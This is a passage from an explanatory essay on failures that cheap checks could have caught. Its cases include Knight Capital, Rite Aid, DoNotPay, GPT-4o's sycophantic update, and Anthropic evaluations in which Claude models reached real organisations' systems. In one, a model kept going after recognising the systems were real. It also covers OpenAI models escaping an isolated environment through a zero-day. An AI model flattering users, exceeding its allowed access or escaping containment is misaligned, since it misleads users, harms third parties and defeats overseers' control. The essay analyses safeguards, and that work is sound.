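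Pitman also dismissed a negligence suit by airline passengers, ruling that a federal law, the Airline Deregulation Act, overrode their claims (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). An appeals court upheld his decision in May 2026. A passenger has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

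### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, a mistake at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, caused more than $460 million in trading losses in 45 minutes and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight's automated router, which sent customers' orders to the stock market, made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 small orders.

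Knight had just updated the code for its router, which ran on eight servers. Feldman reports in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and that no second technician checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an older function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The setting activated the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it activated the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

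A technician could have found the problem by calculating a short fingerprint of the program file on each of the eight servers and comparing the results. This exhaustive check of whether every server has the same code takes seconds, or minutes by hand. Checking one server at random would have had a seven in eight chance of missing the outdated one, and checking four would still have had a one in two chance. If the router divided orders evenly, a single trial order would have been no better than checking one server.

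Eight fingerprint comparisons would have been enough to detect the missing copy that caused the day's failure. Matching fingerprints would not have shown that the new code was correct, since all eight servers could have had the same faulty program.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 automatic emails about an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. After trading began, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers as well.

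The SEC (2013) concluded that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed how well its controls worked. It also criticised Knight for having no written procedure that required a second technician to review such an installation. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight admitted the SEC's jurisdiction but not its other findings, which no court tested at trial.

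Unlike CrowdStrike, Knight had no contract that shifted the loss to its customers. It lost almost 40 times as much in the market as it paid in the settlement, so it had a strong financial reason to compare the eight servers. Liability can encourage a firm to make a check only if someone there thinks of it, so the SEC's criticism of the missing written procedure was important.

### Rite Aid and DoNotPay

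No one can test a facial recognition system on every face or a legal chatbot on every question. In two actions over such products, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, objected that the companies had not tested even a sample of inputs.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested or asked about the system's accuracy before using it, and had not monitored its accuracy afterwards.

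Rite Aid could have asked employees who were not in the database to walk past the cameras. If the system wrongly matches one person in 1,000, a test with 3,000 different people has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false match. The company employed tens of thousands of people, and the test would have taken each participant perhaps a few minutes. Rite Aid would have needed a separate false-match rate for each racial group, with a large enough sample from each, because the FTC alleged that false matches were more common in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

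Checking the system's own records would have taken even less work. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, wrote that over five days the system had issued more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all for the same image in the database. One person could not have visited all those stores. A short program can go through all of the approximately 405,000 pairs among 900 alerts in less than a second and report any two that are too far apart for one person to have caused both. This check is exhaustive over the records, and although it finds only the false matches that are physically impossible, it would have found many in this case.

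Rite Aid settled, and the order bars it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and sets testing requirements for any similar systems it uses later. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of stores. The claim that it ran no tests therefore remains an allegation.

DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not employed lawyers to assess its quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its product performs like a real lawyer. It did not admit liability.

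A modest test would have been affordable. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes half an hour to review each document, reviewing 50 documents costs $7,500. Even if all 50 had been good, the failure rate could still have been as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the test would not have proved that the chatbot equalled a lawyer. But if the chatbot's work was often poor, the test could quickly have shown that it fell short.

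Because the FTC accused DoNotPay of deceiving its customers, it only had to show that the company had made a claim about quality without evidence, not that a test would have found bad documents. Clifford similarly blamed the shipowner for believing without evidence that his ship was safe, whether or not it sank.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

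In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the new version had done well in its standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, but that some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, though sycophancy was against its own published guidelines for the model. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

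The fault was therefore foreseeable, and researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company, had already published tests for it in 2023. One kind of test gives a model the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compares the amount of praise. A thousand pairs, at 500 tokens for each prompt and its answer, use a million tokens. Even at $10 per million tokens, that costs $10, although writing the pairs and choosing a reliable judge takes people days. The test covers only a sample of possible inputs, because users can ask for an opinion on anything, but the update flattered users often enough that a sample would probably have revealed the fault.

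It is less certain that the result would have changed OpenAI's decision. The company had already set aside a warning from its testers and relied on the numbers instead. A measured rise in sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' impression, especially if OpenAI had agreed beforehand on a limit that would stop the release. Without such a limit, managers might have weighed one bad score against many good ones and released the update anyway. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release, even when other results are good.

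This is OpenAI's own admission and is not backed by a finding from a court or regulator. It is unusually complete, since OpenAI named both the missing evaluation and the warning it had overruled.

### A test environment with an open connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been doing exercises to find a piece of secret information on fictional companies' computers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran these evaluations with an outside partner, Irregular.

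The machines that the models used had live internet access, although the prompts described the exercise as a simulation without it. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says that neither company knew of it until the review in July. The earliest incidents had occurred in April. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the secret, and in one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

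Listing the computers that each machine could reach would almost certainly have revealed the open connection. The list should have contained only the machines in the exercise, so any public website on it would have been a mistake. The tester could also have skipped the full list and tried to connect to one website, which takes seconds and, if it succeeds, proves that the internet is reachable. The tester would have had to try this from every machine a model could use, because a single machine with an open connection would give the model access to the internet.

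Anthropic doesn't report having tried this on the faulty set-up, but it accepts that carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Looking up the fictional company's name would also have shown that it belonged to a real website.

Proving that an environment is sealed takes more work than proving that it is open. A failed connection to one website shows only that that route is closed. IPv4, the older internet address format, has 4.3 billion addresses, and trying them all on a single port at 10,000 attempts a second takes about five days. Engineers can avoid most of this work by blocking every connection except those on a short list, then checking that rule and each exception. The rule covers billions of addresses at once, just as a solver can exclude many inputs with a single deduction.

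Reading a small sample of the evaluation records would have been a poor substitute for the check that was not made. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found that six were involved in the three incidents. A random sample of 100 runs would have had only a 0.4 percent chance of including any of the six, and an even chance would have required a sample of about 15,400. Anthropic's full review found all three incidents by its second day, so checking every record was feasible, but it could only detect the harm after it had happened.

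The harm was easy to foresee, because the exercises measured how well the models could break into computers and Anthropic had deliberately left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. There is therefore a strong case for calling the omission careless. Two companies shared the work, and each may have relied on the other. That would explain the gap but not excuse it, since either company could have tried to open a website.

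No court or regulator's finding supports this account. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible, and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgement comes from the company that built the models, and the evidence for it is mixed. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, while another recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A closed connection would have protected the three organisations from all of the models, whatever a review concludes.

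### A flaw that nobody had listed

Anthropic began its review because of a similar incident at OpenAI. That incident is much harder to blame on the lack of a simple check. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's summary, the models got out by exploiting a *zero-day*, a previously unknown flaw.

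OpenAI could not have tested for this flaw before the escape, because nobody knew what to test for. Now that the flaw is known, a tester could check for it in minutes. A list of the computers that the environment was supposed to reach could have been correct and still not have revealed the flaw, because the models opened a route that was not on it.

OpenAI could have paid specialists to search for unknown flaws, but such a search has no finite list of cases to check, and there is no general way to tell when it is complete. If a month's search cost $100,000 and had a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw that matters, it would be worth the money only if the expected loss from that flaw was more than $1 million. That could well be true when powerful models are under test, but finding nothing would not show that the environment was safe. With hindsight, people will also tend to overestimate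 how likely the search was to succeed.

This defence excuses only the failure to test for that particular flaw. Any complicated program may contain unknown flaws, and OpenAI could foresee that a model with strong hacking skills might find one. It therefore had reason to prepare for an escape by a route it couldn't predict, for example with an alarm that stops a run when a machine contacts an outside address. A tester can check that alarm by opening a test connection and seeing whether the run stops. Skipping this test would be much harder to excuse than missing the flaw.
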